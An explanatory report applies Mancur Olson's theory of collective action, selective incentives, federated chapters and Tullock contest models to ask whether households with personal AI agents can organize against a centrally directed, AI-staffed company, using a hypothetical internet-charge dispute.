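# Federated associations and selective incentives as ways for people with AI tools to organize

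## The question and the terms it needs

Collective action is the effort of people who share an interest to secure it together. Large groups often fail at it. The tenants of a city or the workers in an industry may all want the same thing and still never form an organization that can ask for it. Yet unions and civic associations once enrolled millions of people. They relied heavily on selective incentives, which are benefits only members can have, and on federation, a structure of small local groups under a common centre. The question is whether capable AI assistants have made such organizations easier to build and run, and whether that would be enough against an opponent that uses the same technology under single management.

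In a hypothetical case, a company that sells home internet to a million households asks the state regulator for permission to add a charge of $3 a month. Each household would lose $36 a year, and the company would gain $36 million. Every household has an AI assistant that can read the bill, look for a cheaper provider and draft a complaint. The company has a few thousand AI agents, which are programs built on a language model that carry out whole tasks, such as filing a document or making a purchase, without step-by-step instructions. These agents write the submissions to the regulator, prepare replies to likely objections and haggle with customers who threaten to leave. One manager decides what all of them work on. The households have far more assistants than the company has agents, but each household can direct only its own assistant to fight the charge.

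The hopeful view is that power stays dispersed as long as access to AI is wide. Mark Zuckerberg, chief executive of Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, set out this view in full in his August 2026 essay *The Future is for Everyone*. He argued that society should distribute very capable AI widely rather than leave it with a few institutions. As tools improve, he wrote, "each person will become more capable of shaping the future, not less." Meta sells such tools, so the essay also promotes its product, and ABC News' *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* (2026) noted that critics derided the essay as fantastical. But people who don't sell AI agents hold a version of the same view. *Extreme power concentration*, a 2025 profile from the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, includes wide access to the best AI among its proposed safeguards, along with tools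 that help people reason and coordinate.

The objection is that dispersed people still have to organize, while the company already acts as one. The German sociologists Claus Offe and Helmut Wiesenthal made a similar point about workers and employers in 1980. According to *two logics of collective action offie* (2010), a set of anonymous reading notes on their essay, they contrasted labour, which consists of separate individuals with many needs, with capital, which is already integrated and has only one need. AI may widen that gap. 80,000 Hours points out that large undertakings have so far needed many human workers (the Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, and Amazon needs 1.5 million), and that their leaders had to persuade those workers that the work was at least acceptable. A small group with an AI workforce could skip that step, but the households in the example would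 still have to persuade one another.

Saying that a company "acts as one" is an approximation, because divisions quarrel and employees leak documents or leave. But a company has managers with the right to give orders and a budget that does not depend on anyone's goodwill, and a million customers start with neither.

### Three obstacles

The households may disagree about the charge. A family in a village with a poor connection might welcome it if the money pays for a new line. AI could help by making people's preferences easier to aggregate, as 80,000 Hours mentions, but how a group works out what it wants is a separate subject. Even if every household wanted the same thing, free-riding and the cost of organizing would remain. The rest of this report is about these two obstacles, which federations and benefits for members are supposed to overcome.

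Suppose that a campaign certain to defeat the charge costs $1 million, or $1 from each household. If every household pays, each comes out $35 ahead in the first year. A household that free-rides, keeping its dollar while the others pay, comes out $36 ahead, because a campaign with $999,999 works as well as one with $1 million. But if enough households free-ride, there is no campaign and every household loses $36. The company does not face this problem, because it collects the whole $36 million and so is willing to pay the full cost of its own campaign.

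Organization costs are the costs of communicating and bargaining, and of setting up, staffing and running the group. Somebody has to find the households, keep the list, collect the dollars, settle on a demand and sit through the hearing. AI assistants can plausibly take over this kind of work. One example of everyday use in OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* is an assistant that spots a scheduling conflict at a volunteer event and helps rearrange the shifts.

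Cheaper organizing seems to solve only part of the free-rider problem. If assistants cut the cost of the campaign from $1 million to $10,000, that is still nearly 300 times what any single household stands to gain in a year. No household would pay it alone out of self-interest, and each would have the same reason as before to wait for the others unless the cost fell below $36. But a cheaper campaign needs fewer contributors, and some people do contribute out of indignation or duty. A few hundred indignant people who give $30 each are much easier to find than a million who give a dollar. The example also assumes that the company's costs stay the same. If its agents become cheaper too, the households may need a bigger campaign to win, which could cancel the saving. Much of the disagreement about AI and collective action is over whether falling costs favour the dispersed side or only lead both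 sides to campaign more.

### The terms in ordinary words

A collective good is a benefit that reaches everyone in a group, whether or not they helped to obtain it. If half the residents of a dark lane pay for a lamp, the other half get the light too. If a regulator refused the internet charge, that would be a collective good for the households. A union's wage scale is a collective good for everyone who works under it.

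Free-riding means enjoying a collective good while leaving others to provide it, like a housemate who enjoys a clean kitchen but never cleans it. A free-rider need not be lazy or cynical. Someone with two jobs who agrees with a campaign but never gets round to joining it is also free-riding.

A selective incentive is a reward given only to people who contribute, or a penalty imposed only on those who don't. For example, a motoring club may lobby for better roads, which benefit every driver, but tow only its members' cars, and many people join for the towing. An allotment society uses a penalty for the same purpose when it fines plot-holders who miss the spring clean-up. The economist Mancur Olson gave the idea its standard form in the 1960s, as part of an account of why large groups fail to act.

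The other device, federation, relies on the fact that small groups suffer less from free-riding. A federation joins small local groups, called chapters, under a common centre, often with a regional tier between. Scouting, for example, has local troops, regional councils and a national body. A chapter is small enough for its members to know one another. If the parents in a Scout troop take turns driving to camp, they all know who has not driven yet, which a national office could not find out or do much about.

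Two more terms describe the opponents in the internet case. An augmented population is many separate people who each have capable AI tools but no common command. Commuters with navigation apps are an example, since each can find a way round a traffic jam but none can direct the others to a different road. An AI-staffed rival is a centrally directed organization in which AI systems do most of the work, such as a letting agency where three managers oversee software that sets rents, answers tenants and prepares court papers. An organization can be a rival without being hostile, if it wants something the population does not want or offers people the same services as their association does.

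Most real organizations fall between the two. A union whose staff use AI for paperwork has officers and a treasury, so it is more than an augmented population, but its members have to be persuaded in a way that software agents do not.

### What each side has in late 2026

Assistants like the one in the example are now available, some for free. Meta launched its agent, Muse, in the United States on 8 September 2026. *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent* (Constantin, 2026) reports a free tier and subscriptions at $20 and $100 a month. Muse reads email, books travel, fills in forms, negotiates, and pays with the user's card, and it keeps working after the user closes the app. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, followed later in September with agents called Dots, at first only for subscribers paying $100 a month. *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company opened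 them to the $20 plan on 2 December. Dots can browse the web, send email and make purchases through accounts their users connect.

User numbers are public mainly for Muse. Zuckerberg told investors on Meta's *Third Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call*, on 21 October 2026, that more than 10 million people in the US and Canada had set up the agent in a month and a half, and that about 25% of them, or roughly 2.5 million, used it on any given day. The Information's *Meta’s Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users*, based on internal data from some point in the first weeks, reported that more than 3 million people a week gave Muse at least one prompt and more than 4 million used it in any way. So many fewer people regularly rely on the agent than have one, though the regular users already outnumber the households in the example. Forlini gives no user count for Dots.

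People seem to use these agents mostly for private ends. Meta named shopping as the most common use, with an average purchase of over $200, and email and calendars as the next most common connections. ABC News' *What to know about Meta's Muse AI agent* (2026) quotes users who had cancelled forgotten subscriptions and one who had got a lower internet bill. In the invented case, a household whose assistant has already negotiated a lower bill has less reason to join a campaign against the charge, and the company might find it cheaper to give discounts to customers who complain than to drop the charge for everyone. Better individual tools could therefore weaken collective action, though nobody has measured whether they do.

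The agents also lack a common command by design. According to Constantin, each Muse user gets an isolated virtual machine, a walled-off computer in Meta's data centres that holds the agent and the user's data, so one person's agent cannot reach another's. This is a sensible security measure, and it makes Muse's users an augmented population in the strict sense. The isolation may not last, because Meta told investors that it wants billions of Muses to work together in a network. Such a network could greatly lower organization costs, but Meta would be at its centre, and users could only leave, not vote out its leaders as members of a federation usually can.

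Price also matters because an association that offered an AI assistant as a selective incentive would be competing with Muse's free tier. An ordinary assistant is therefore probably a weak incentive to join. A more specialized one, with information about the members' contract or their landlord's record, might work better.

Companies can buy the same products and more. OpenAI switches Dots on by default for ChatGPT Enterprise, its plan for large organizations. Meta is building a separate business to sell its models to companies, and it tests how well its strongest released model, Muse Wonder, can improve Meta's own recommendation and advertising systems without human help. Some firms also have better AI than the public can get. 80,000 Hours observes that AI companies already use some models internally without releasing them, and suggests in the same profile that organizations could become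 top-heavy, with more managers who each oversee many agents. It is hard to say how many companies already work like that, because firms have little reason to publish the size of their agent teams, unlike the user numbers that Meta is eager to announce.

AI is getting cheaper, and the savings should reach tenants' associations and letting agencies alike. According to Forlini, OpenAI says GPT-6.2 Sol does harder everyday tasks at about one-seventh the cost of GPT-6 Astra, which is partly how Dots reached the cheaper plan. Meta expects to make Muse more than ten times as cost-efficient within a year. But Meta intends to reserve its most advanced models and extra computing for people who pay, and an organization with one budget can buy more of both than a volunteer treasurer can.

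A small dispute in September 2026 partly resembled the internet case. Amazon refused Muse access to its website, and ABC News reported that a pop-up message told users that "unauthorized AI" violated Amazon's terms. This single decision by one company affected every Muse user who wanted to shop there. Those users had no association that could bargain with Amazon for them. But Meta's interests were close to theirs, so the dispute was at least as much between two companies as between a company and a dispersed public.

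### Kinds of evidence

Olson's argument, or a mathematical model of a contest, can show how far organization costs would have to fall before a federation of a given size could match a unified opponent. The answer depends on the assumptions, and the actual costs have to be measured.

Experiments on contributing to a group can isolate causes because the experimenter changes one thing, such as the size of the group or a reward for those who give, and compares what people contribute. Laboratory experiments usually involve small sums and short sessions, and students dividing a few dollars for an hour are in a very different situation from members of a union with a strike fund. Field experiments with real organizations are more realistic, but they usually test one appeal or benefit at a time.

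When a legislature or court changes what unions may charge, or which benefits come with membership, many people face a new incentive on a known date. Researchers can compare them with people in places where the rules stayed the same. But governments often change several rules at once, which makes the comparison harder. Many of these changes also remove an incentive from an existing organization, so they do not show that adding an incentive would create a new organization.

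The historical record covers mass federations at full size and over decades. It can establish that federations with chapters and member benefits once enrolled millions of people. It is much weaker evidence on whether the chapters and benefits caused that enrolment, partly because associations that collapsed early left fewer papers.

Reports of AI being used by associations or against them are the only evidence about the current technology, and they are also the weakest kind of evidence. Many come from the organization that bought the tool or the firm that sold it. They tend to cover a few months and count messages sent or hours saved, which are easier to count than members gained or disputes won. A report from one side is also little evidence of what happens once its opponent has the same tools.

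## Olson's theory of free-riding, member benefits and federations

Olson (1965), in *The Logic of Collective Action*, argued that people with a common interest will not necessarily act on it, even if they are all rational and agree about what the group needs. Until the 1960s most social scientists had assumed that they would, much as one person acts on a private interest. Olson compared a large group to the firms in a competitive industry. Wheat farmers, for example, would all gain from a higher price, but a farmer who grows less just has less wheat to sell at the same price. So each grows as much as is profitable, and the price falls. Farmers face the same choice when deciding whether to pay dues to a farm lobby. One farmer's dues will not decide whether the government supports the price of wheat, and a farmer who pays nothing gets the higher price too.

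Olson supported the claim with the example of taxes. He observed that no major state in modern history has managed to support itself on voluntary contributions, even though governments can appeal to patriotism and often to a shared religion or ideology, and provide law and order, which almost everyone wants. The comparison somewhat overstates the difficulty for associations, which need far less money from each person than a state does.

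### When one member pays for everyone

In some groups free-riding does not prevent action, because one member gains enough to pay for the collective good alone. Let V be the group's total gain from the good, C its cost, and F the fraction of the gain that goes to one member. That member comes out ahead by paying for everything if F × V is greater than C, which Olson wrote as F > C/V. His example was property owners who want a tax rebate. If the rebate would save the owners in a town $1 million and the lobbying costs $100,000, C/V is one-tenth. Someone who owns a fifth of the property would save $200,000 and could sensibly pay for the lobbying alone. If a thousand people own equal amounts, each would save only $1,000, so none of them would gain by paying the full $100,000.

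The member who pays will usually buy too little. The owner of a fifth of the property gets only 20 cents of each dollar the group saves, and so stops when another dollar of lobbying would bring the group less than $5. The group would gain from more lobbying until another dollar brought in only $1. The smaller owners add nothing, because they already have at least as much lobbying as they would have bought for themselves. Olson described this as a tendency for the small to exploit the great, and he thought it might help explain why large countries pay so much of the cost of NATO.

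### Privileged, intermediate and latent groups

Olson called a group privileged if at least one member would gain by paying the full cost of the collective good. Such a group will probably get the good, possibly without any organization. In an intermediate group, nobody gains enough to pay alone, but there are few enough members that the others notice when one stops paying. Eight shops that split the $8,000 cost of a night guard are an example. If one drops out, the cost to each of the others rises from $1,000 to $1,143, and they may cancel the guard. An owner tempted to drop out can foresee this and may keep paying. Olson thought that theory could not predict whether an intermediate group would get its collective good, because the result depends on bargaining.

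A group is latent when no one member's contribution noticeably affects any other member. If one of a million people stops paying, for example, nobody else has a reason to react. Olson concluded that a latent group will not provide itself with a collective good unless it can offer selective incentives. The number of members is the most obvious influence on whether others notice a contribution, but not the only one. A group of 500 in which one member has half the property may be privileged, while a group of 200 equals may be latent.

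Among other evidence for the strength of small groups, Olson cited research by the sociologist John James on a large bank, where subgroups that took action had 6.5 members on average and those that did not had 14. This fits the theory but is weak support for it, since organizations may choose small committees for decisions because large ones talk for too long.

Size works against a group in three ways, and the effects add up:

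- Each member gets a smaller fraction of the gain, and so has less reason to pay for it.
- It becomes less likely that any handful of members will gain enough between them to pay for even a small amount.
- Organization costs rise, because there are more people to find and bring to an agreement. (Olson allowed that the cost per person might fall.)

AI most directly lowers organization costs. It may also help a few keen members act for the rest, since a cheaper campaign needs fewer people to fund it. But it cannot change the fraction of the gain that each person gets, which in a group of a million equal members is one-millionth, however little the campaign costs.

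### A law worth $100 to each of a million people

Suppose a million people would each gain $100 from a new law. A campaign for it with $10 million is certain to succeed, and a smaller one has a proportionally smaller chance, so $5 million buys a 50% chance. If one of these people gives $10, the chance of success rises by one in a million, which is worth $0.0001 to the giver (one-millionth of $100).

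If AI cuts the cost of the campaign to a tenth, every dollar achieves ten times as much. The $10 gift then returns $0.001 to the giver, still far too little to persuade anyone thinking only of the money.

| Cost of a campaign that is certain to win | Average return to the giver from a $10 gift | Average return to the whole group |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | $0.0001 | $100 |
| $1 million | $0.001 | $1,000 |
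| $10,000 | $0.10 | $100,000 |
| $100 | $10 | $10 million |

As with the internet charge, a purely self-interested member has no reason to pay unless the whole campaign costs less than the $100 that member would gain. If it does, the million people become a privileged group.

A few kinds of action might get that cheap. Suppose a public landlord raises a fee for all its tenants without giving the legally required notice. One tenant's AI assistant could find the missed deadline, then draft and file an objection. If a tribunal cancelled the increase, every tenant would benefit. A public records request or a complaint that a company has broken a published rule might work the same way. These actions are mostly reading and writing, and one competent document can be enough without many supporters. But filing fees, a hearing or the risk of having to pay the other side's lawyers could easily push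 the cost back above $100. A strike cannot become this cheap, because its main cost is the strikers' lost wages. Advertising probably can't either, since campaigns have to bid against everyone else who wants the same audience.

Olson allowed for something like this in a footnote. He wrote that even a group of millions could have a small amount of a collective good if it cost so little that any one member would gain by buying it for everybody. He considered the case "empirically trivial", but AI could make it less so for legal and administrative work. His other reservation still applies, because the member who pays will buy only as much as is worth the price to one person. The tenant might pay to file the objection but not to appeal. And if any tenant could file for $60, each would prefer that somebody else did it, though Olson thought a privileged group was unlikely to keep waiting forever.

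People may also free-ride less when contributing takes too little effort or money for them to notice. Olson used this idea to explain why people vote and sign petitions. He suggested that people ignore effort and expense below a certain threshold, so someone who would never pay union dues voluntarily might still vote to make everyone pay them. An AI assistant that fills in a form in seconds could bring more kinds of contribution below that threshold, such as writing to a legislator or commenting on a proposed regulation. But a legislator who knows that a letter took its sender no effort may give it less weight.

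### Benefits for members, and competitors who undercut them

Olson thought that for anything more expensive, a latent group needs selective incentives worth more to each member than that member's share of the cost. These incentives can be penalties, and he held that compulsory membership was by far the most important reason large national unions survived. Olson's dictionary entry *collective action* (2008) adds that some groups have much better access to selective incentives than others. Employed people gather at a workplace, where they can form a picket line and sometimes make union membership a condition of the job. The unemployed have no shared workplace and no job that could require membership. Olson wrote that doctors and lawyers usually organized before manual workers did.

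An association that cannot compel people to join can sell them a private service and pay for the collective good out of the surplus, which is called by-product provision. Suppose it charges dues of $10 a year for a service, such as legal advice, that is worth $15 to a member and costs $6 to supply. Each member gains $5 by joining, whatever happens to the law, and the association keeps $4. With a million members it has $4 million for its campaign, which in the example buys a 40% chance of success. If AI cut the cost of a guaranteed win to $1 million, 250,000 members would be enough to pay for it. Cheaper campaigning therefore helps an association with a profitable service much more than one that has to appeal to its members' self-interest for donations.

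One of Olson's examples was the American Medical Association (AMA), the main organization of doctors in the United States. In his account, doctors needed their medical society because its members would testify for one another in malpractice suits, and they also wanted its journal, which 89% of doctors in a Michigan survey received. Olson saw the AMA's political power as a by-product of these services. The American Association of University Professors had about 67,000 members in 1965 but far less influence. Professors got their journals and conferences from separate learned societies, and Olson thought the association could have rivalled the AMA if it had controlled them. The comparison illustrates his theory but is a weak test of it, because the two professions differ in many other ways.

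People who join an association for its services may not support its campaigns. Olson noted that members may stay even when the leaders pursue aims the members oppose. This makes an association stable, but it also means a large membership is poor evidence that members support what it asks for.

A more serious difficulty is that a competitor with no campaign to support can undercut the association by selling the same legal advice for $6. A member who switches saves $4 a year and loses only $0.00004 from the campaign having $4 less. This objection is usually credited to the economist George Stigler (*Free Riders and Collective Action*, 1974). Olson had already conceded part of it in 1965, when he wrote that an organization in a perfectly competitive market would have no surplus to spend on lobbying unless it had some special advantage. But he thought that markets with some monopoly power were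 far more common. He also suggested that the political and commercial sides of an association could help each other, for example if lobbying won lower taxes for its business.

Mayer (2002), in *On the Efficiency of By-Product Lobbying*, described one possible advantage of this kind by treating the association as the only seller of its service. It can then charge members different prices, which leaves more money for lobbying. Knowing members' circumstances helps it set those prices. A union may know, for instance, who has just been promoted. This advantage could shrink if commercial AI assistants that read their users' email come to know them better than the union does.

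A full monopoly may not be necessary. Pecorino (2001), in *Can by-product lobbying firms compete?*, modelled a market of similar but not identical services, in which a seller can charge slightly more than its rivals without losing every customer. He showed that an association could enter this market and pay for more lobbying than people would have provided without it, even when profit-making firms could also enter. This is a fairly modest result, since people in a large group would provide very little on their own. Pecorino (2010), in *By-product lobbying with rival public goods*, showed that if each extra user leaves even slightly less of the collective good for the others, provision falls as the population grows, unless the number of associations grows too. This applies to a legal aid fund, whose staff time is limited, but not to a new law.

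The law can also keep competitors out. Olson pointed to American states that required every practising lawyer to belong to the state bar association, so no cheaper rival could replace it. Other benefits are hard to copy because they come from the members themselves. A software company can sell a doctor a legal database, but it cannot supply colleagues who are willing to testify. A union can offer its members a vote on the contract, which is also hard for an outside company to copy.

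AI makes some services cheaper to supply, but the competitor can still undercut the association. If the cost of legal advice falls from $6 to $1, the association can cut its dues from $10 to $5 and still keep $4 for its campaign. The competitor can also cut its price to $1, so members still save $4 by leaving. The competitor's advantage always equals the amount the association adds for its campaign, so a cheaper campaign helps more. If $1 million guarantees a win, a million members need to contribute only $1 each. With legal advice at the original $6, dues would then be $7. Some members would leave to save a dollar, but many would probably not bother.

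### How a federation uses social pressure

Social approval can also be a selective incentive, because a group can snub people who shirk and honour those who help. Olson thought this normally works only where people meet face to face. He observed that in a farming community, the farmer who sells the most usually has the highest status, even though that farmer does the most to lower the price for everyone else. Farmers compare themselves with the people they know, who are only a tiny part of the group that shares their interest in a high price.

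Olson made an exception for federations, which he called "federal" groups. If the centre provides a service that the chapters want, it may be able to persuade them to press their members to contribute to the federation's goals. Olson wrote only a few sentences about this idea and gave no figures, but extending the example shows why the centre's service is necessary.

If the million people form 20,000 chapters of 50, each chapter's share of the $10 million campaign is $500, or $10 a member. The law is worth $5,000 to each chapter, but a chapter's $500 raises the chance of success by only one in 20,000, which is worth 25 cents to its 50 members combined. A chapter that cared only about its own gain from the law would therefore free-ride, just as an individual would.

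Now suppose that the centre offers each chapter insurance and training for $700 a year. The chapter's 50 members together value these at $1,000, and they cost the centre $200, which leaves $500 for the campaign. To keep the deal, the chapter's treasurer asks each member for $14. A member who refuses saves $14 and still gets the benefits, but 49 acquaintances know about it, which many people would pay $14 to avoid.

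The arrangement can fail at either level. Asking a neighbour for overdue money is unpleasant, so everyone in the chapter would rather somebody else did it. An insurance company could also still undercut the price by offering the chapter the same package for $200. The chapter's officers would then decide whether to leave, and they may be more loyal to the cause than the average member or may just be more careful with money.

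AI could make the centre's services cheaper and do the treasurer's bookkeeping, but it is less clear that AI could replace the treasurer. Members probably take a reminder from software less seriously than one from somebody they will see again next week.

### Publicity, pledges and persuasion

Olson dismissed in footnotes some devices that might have let large groups act collectively without selective incentives. AI has made all of them easier to use, so his reasons for dismissing them are worth re-examining.

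A group could artificially make contributions noticeable by publishing who has paid and what difference it made. Olson accepted that this was possible and credited the economist Jerome Rothenberg with the point, but he knew of no organization that had done much of this beyond improving information. Software can now easily keep such records for a million people, but those people would be reading about strangers. If one person in a million withholds $10, each of the others would have to pay an extra thousandth of a cent to make it up, and reading about it gives them no more reason to react than they had before.

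Publicity should work better inside a chapter, where people know the names on the list. A federation could also give each chapter its training only if 45 of its 50 members have paid, so that one person's payment matters to the 49 others. AI could administer 20,000 such targets at little cost, which would have taken a great deal of clerical work in 1965. One risk is that a landlord could use a list of who has paid a tenants' association. Another is that some people will avoid any group that tracks who contributes.

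Conditional pledges are another possible remedy. A critic suggested to Olson that a large organization could ask for pledges and go ahead only if everyone, or nearly everyone, signed. Olson answered that if the plan did not need every signature, each person would expect their own to make no difference and would not sign. If it did need every signature, he said, each person could hold out for a bribe, and the plan would probably collapse.

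Online pledges with automatic refunds remove the fear of paying into a campaign that fails, but they do much less about free-riding. Suppose the $10 million campaign goes ahead if 500,000 of the million people pledge $20 each. In the most favourable case, where everyone else is exactly 50% likely to sign, one more pledge has about a one in 1,250 chance of deciding whether the campaign goes ahead. Multiplied by the $100 gain, that makes the pledge worth eight cents. If the others are 49% likely to sign, the pledge is worth practically nothing, because the total will almost certainly fall short with or without it.

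The result is different in a chapter. Suppose a local benefit worth $100 to each of 50 members depends on 45 of them paying $14, and each of the others is 90% likely to pay. One person's pledge then has an 18% chance of being decisive, which makes it worth about $18 to that person. This is more than the $14 payment, so a self-interested member would sign. Olson's objection therefore holds for one huge pledge drive, but it does not rule out thousands of small ones, as long as each chapter has something at stake that people value.

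Olson also doubted that groups could rely on mass persuasion to organize. He wrote that propaganda in the mass media might create a kind of social pressure even among strangers, but that a group cannot pay for propaganda until it has organized, and it may be unable to organize without propaganda. AI weakens this argument. One enthusiast with a few hundred dollars can now produce articles, videos and personal letters that once needed a paid staff. Getting people's attention is still hard, though, because every other cause and company can produce more material too. Olson doubted as well that persuasion could raise enough money once it had reached people, because even nation-states, with all their emotional appeal, have to tax. That argument applies less to a campaign that needs only a few dollars a year.

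### Criticisms of the theory

Much of the criticism of Olson accepts that free-riding is a real obstacle and asks whether selective incentives are the main way round it.

Several writers in the late 1960s pointed to political entrepreneurs, people who organize a group because they want office, income or influence for themselves. Olson welcomed the idea in an appendix he added in 1971, but he limited it. In a small group, an entrepreneur whom everyone trusts can save time on bargaining and find a deal that suits all the members. In a latent group no such deal will work, because each member still has no reason to pay, so the successful entrepreneur is the one who invents a new selective incentive. The economist Richard Wagner had also argued that politicians who want votes may pass laws for consumers or farm labourers who have no organization. Olson agreed, but he thought organized groups plainly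 do better, given the special-interest laws that democracies pass. With AI, an entrepreneur needs fewer staff and can try more ideas for less money. That should mean more attempts, though each still needs a source of income.

Outside patrons are a bigger challenge to the theory. The political scientist Jack Walker argued in 1983, from a survey of American interest groups, that many had started with money from foundations, government agencies, companies or rich individuals. Such a group can exist before any member pays. Olson's theory can partly explain this if a patron who shares the group's interest is treated as the large member of a privileged group. But that does not fit a foundation that gains nothing from the law, and Olson himself said his theory was not much use for explaining philanthropic lobbies. If campaigns become ten times cheaper, smaller patrons will be able to start them.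 Patrons would still choose the causes, and a group that depends on them may disappear when they lose interest.

Economists have also qualified the claim that large groups do worse. If a collective good does not run out as more people use it, a bigger group may well get as much of it in total as a smaller one, although it falls further short of the amount that would be best for the group. The sociologists Gerald Marwell and Pamela Oliver went further in their 1980s work on the "critical mass", arguing that a larger population is likely to contain more people with unusual wealth or interest in the outcome, and that a few of them may be able to provide the good for everybody.

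In the example, suppose that a hundred of the million people would gain $150,000 each instead of $100. Together they would gain $15 million, more than the campaign's $10 million cost, and a hundred people can negotiate with one another. If the cost falls to $1 million, seven of them are enough. Stigler made the related argument that firms in an industry often have substantial reasons to join a common effort when their interests are unequal. This is consistent with Olson's account of unequal groups, but Olson also expected that even a small subset would be harder to find and organize in a large population. AI may well make that search much cheaper. Critical mass doesn't help people whose stakes are all small, like the customers facing a charge of $3 a month. Where it does work, the few who pay are likely to ask for the version of the law that suits them.

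The last criticism is that people act for moral reasons, or because they want to show where they stand. Olson replied that guilt and self-respect can be selective incentives, since only people who fail to contribute feel guilty. He still left moral motives out of his explanations. He argued that nobody can prove why a person acted, and he did not think he needed such motives to explain lobbies that mostly seek gains for their own members. This kept the theory testable, but it also left out many of the people who start organizations.

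Olson also made the stronger claim that even an unselfish person would not rationally contribute to a very large group, because the contribution would have no perceptible effect. He wrote that someone who tries to hold back a flood with a pail looks more like a crank than a saint. This argument seems mistaken, because an effect that is tiny for each person can be substantial when a million people share it. In the example, a $10 gift adds a one-in-a-million chance of a law worth $100 million, so on average it brings the group $100. Someone who cares about a stranger's dollar one-tenth as much as their own would break even by giving.

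The cost of campaigning matters a great deal to such a person. If the campaign costs $1 million, the same gift brings the group $1,000 on average, so it is worth making for anyone who values a stranger's dollar at one cent or more. If AI makes campaigns cheaper, it gives purely selfish people almost no new reason to contribute but gives mildly generous people a much stronger reason, unless the other side spends more in response.

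## A model of a contest between a federation and a unified rival

In the example so far, $10 million guarantees a win whatever anyone else does. But most campaigns have opponents, and the cost of winning depends on how hard they fight. Economists usually analyse such disputes with a contest model that Gordon Tullock published in 1980. Each side chooses how much effort to put into advertising, legal work, visits to legislators or anything else that sways the decision, and its chance of winning is its share of the total effort. A side that makes 30 units of effort against its opponent's 70 has a 30% chance of winning.

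In this model, the same million people would each gain $100 from a new law, but now a company would lose $50 million if the law passed. The figures in this section are chosen for easy arithmetic and are not estimates for a real dispute.

### Deriving the chance of winning

The people's chance of winning is p = X/(X + Y), where X is the people's total effort and Y is the company's. Each unit of effort costs the people c1 and the company c2. The company's stake, W, is $50 million. S is the stake of whoever makes the decisions on the people's side, which is $100 if each person decides alone and $100 million if one body decides for everybody.

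Each side adds effort until one more unit costs as much as it brings in. One more unit from the people raises p by about Y/(X + Y)², so they stop when

S × Y/(X + Y)² = c1.

One more unit from the company lowers p by about X/(X + Y)², so the company stops when

W × X/(X + Y)² = c2.

Dividing the first equation by the second removes the squared term and leaves (S × Y)/(W × X) = c1/c2. Rearranged, this is

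X/Y = (S/c1)/(W/c2).

Each side's effort is therefore proportional to its stake divided by its unit cost, and the people's chance of winning is

p = (S/c1) / (S/c1 + W/c2).

Under the same equations, the people spend S × p × (1 − p) and the company spends W × p × (1 − p). *The theory of contests* (Corchón, 2007) derives a version for any number of contenders.

*Rent-seeking for pure public goods* (Katz, Nitzan and Rosenberg, 1990) applies this kind of model to groups of different sizes that compete for a collective good. When unit costs are constant, the number of people in a group does not by itself affect its chance of winning. If another million people also stood to gain $100 each, and everyone still decided alone, S would still be $100 and the chance of winning would stay the same.

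### From one person to a whole federation

The table sets both unit costs at $1. It also adds a regional tier, with 20 regions of 1,000 chapters each.

| Who decides as one | Stake (S) | Chance of winning | People's total spending | Company's spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each person | $100 | 0.0002% | $0.0002 | $100 |
| Each chapter of 50 | $5,000 | 0.01% | $0.50 | $5,000 |
| Each region of 50,000 | $5 million | 9% | $410,000 | $4.1 million |
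| The whole federation | $100 million | 67% | $22 million | $11 million |

In the second row, every chapter has completely solved its own free-rider problem, but the million members still raise only 50 cents in total because each of the 20,000 chapters leaves the campaign to the others. So a federation has to bind its chapters to each other as well as its members to their chapters. In the earlier example, the centre's insurance and training bound the chapters together.

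Dasgupta and Neogi (2017), in *Between-Group Contests over Group-Specific Public Goods with Within-Group Fragmentation*, modeled two communities of equal size competing over how to divide a public good. Each community consists of factions whose members coordinate perfectly with each other but not with other factions. The more fragmented community gets the smaller share. In the simplest case, a community of four equal factions gets a third of the good against a community of two. If the harm people suffer rises as the square of the share lost, so that the first small losses matter less than later ones, the gap narrows to 41% against 59%. Only the largest factions make any effort, so in a federation with one chapter of 5,000 and many of 50, the big chapter would do all the campaigning, with about a 1% chance of success.

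After paying for the campaign, members gain about $44 each on average if the whole federation acts as one, and about $9 if the regions free-ride on each other. Preventing unity is worth as much to the company as unity is to the members. The company keeps practically its whole $50 million against people who decide alone, but its expected profit against a united federation is under $6 million. It could sensibly pay up to $44 million to stop the chapters from combining, for instance by offering some of them a separate deal.

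The model assumes that people are purely self-interested, fully rational and right about what others will do. Sheremeta (2015), in *Behavior in Group Contests*, notes that economists usually make these assumptions, but that laboratory subjects contribute much more than the assumptions imply, up to five times as much in some studies. Contributing five times as much would raise the chance of the people in the first row to only 0.001%. A little generosity would help more. If each of them valued a stranger's dollar at one cent, each would act on a stake of about $1 million, which would raise their chance to 2% and their total spending to about $19,000.

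A few members with large stakes would help for a similar reason. In *Sabotage and Free Riding in Contests with a Group-Specific Public-Good/Bad Prize* (Baik and Lee, 2025), only the member who values the prize most makes an effort, unless some members work against their own side. If one of the million stood to gain $150,000, that person would campaign alone and have about a 0.3% chance of winning. A hundred such people acting together would have a 23% chance.

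The formula also assumes that only effort determines who wins, which is wrong for a court or regulator that pays some attention to the merits. Sheremeta's general version can adjust how strongly effort affects the odds. If the odds depend on the square root of the ratio of efforts, people who decide alone win 0.14% of the time and the united federation wins 59%. Free-riding does much less damage in such a forum, but people who decide alone still lose nearly every case.

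### When AI makes effort cheaper

If AI cuts both sides' unit costs by the same proportion, the odds do not change. Suppose the cost of a unit of effort falls from $1 to 10 cents. The united federation still spends $22 million and the company $11 million. Both now buy ten times as much effort, which leaves ten times as many submissions for somebody to read, but the federation still wins 67% of the time. In the fixed-price campaign, by contrast, a tenfold saving made every contribution ten times as effective.

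The result assumes that the chance of winning depends on the ratio of the two sides' efforts. Corchón also describes models in which it depends on the difference. In those models, an equal cost cut for both sides can help whichever is ahead, because the gap grows when both do more. Corchón considers such models problematic because their answers change if spending is measured in cents instead of dollars. But they may still be realistic in some cases, since a legislator might well ignore a margin of ten letters and notice a margin of a thousand.

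Unequal cost cuts can make the company the likely winner. If AI halves the federation's unit cost and cuts the company's tenfold, S/c1 is $200 million and W/c2 is $500 million. The federation's chance of winning then falls from 67% to about 29%, even though it spends $20 million and the company spends $10 million. Its members' average gain drops from $44 to $8. For even odds, the federation would need to cut its unit cost fivefold instead of halving it.

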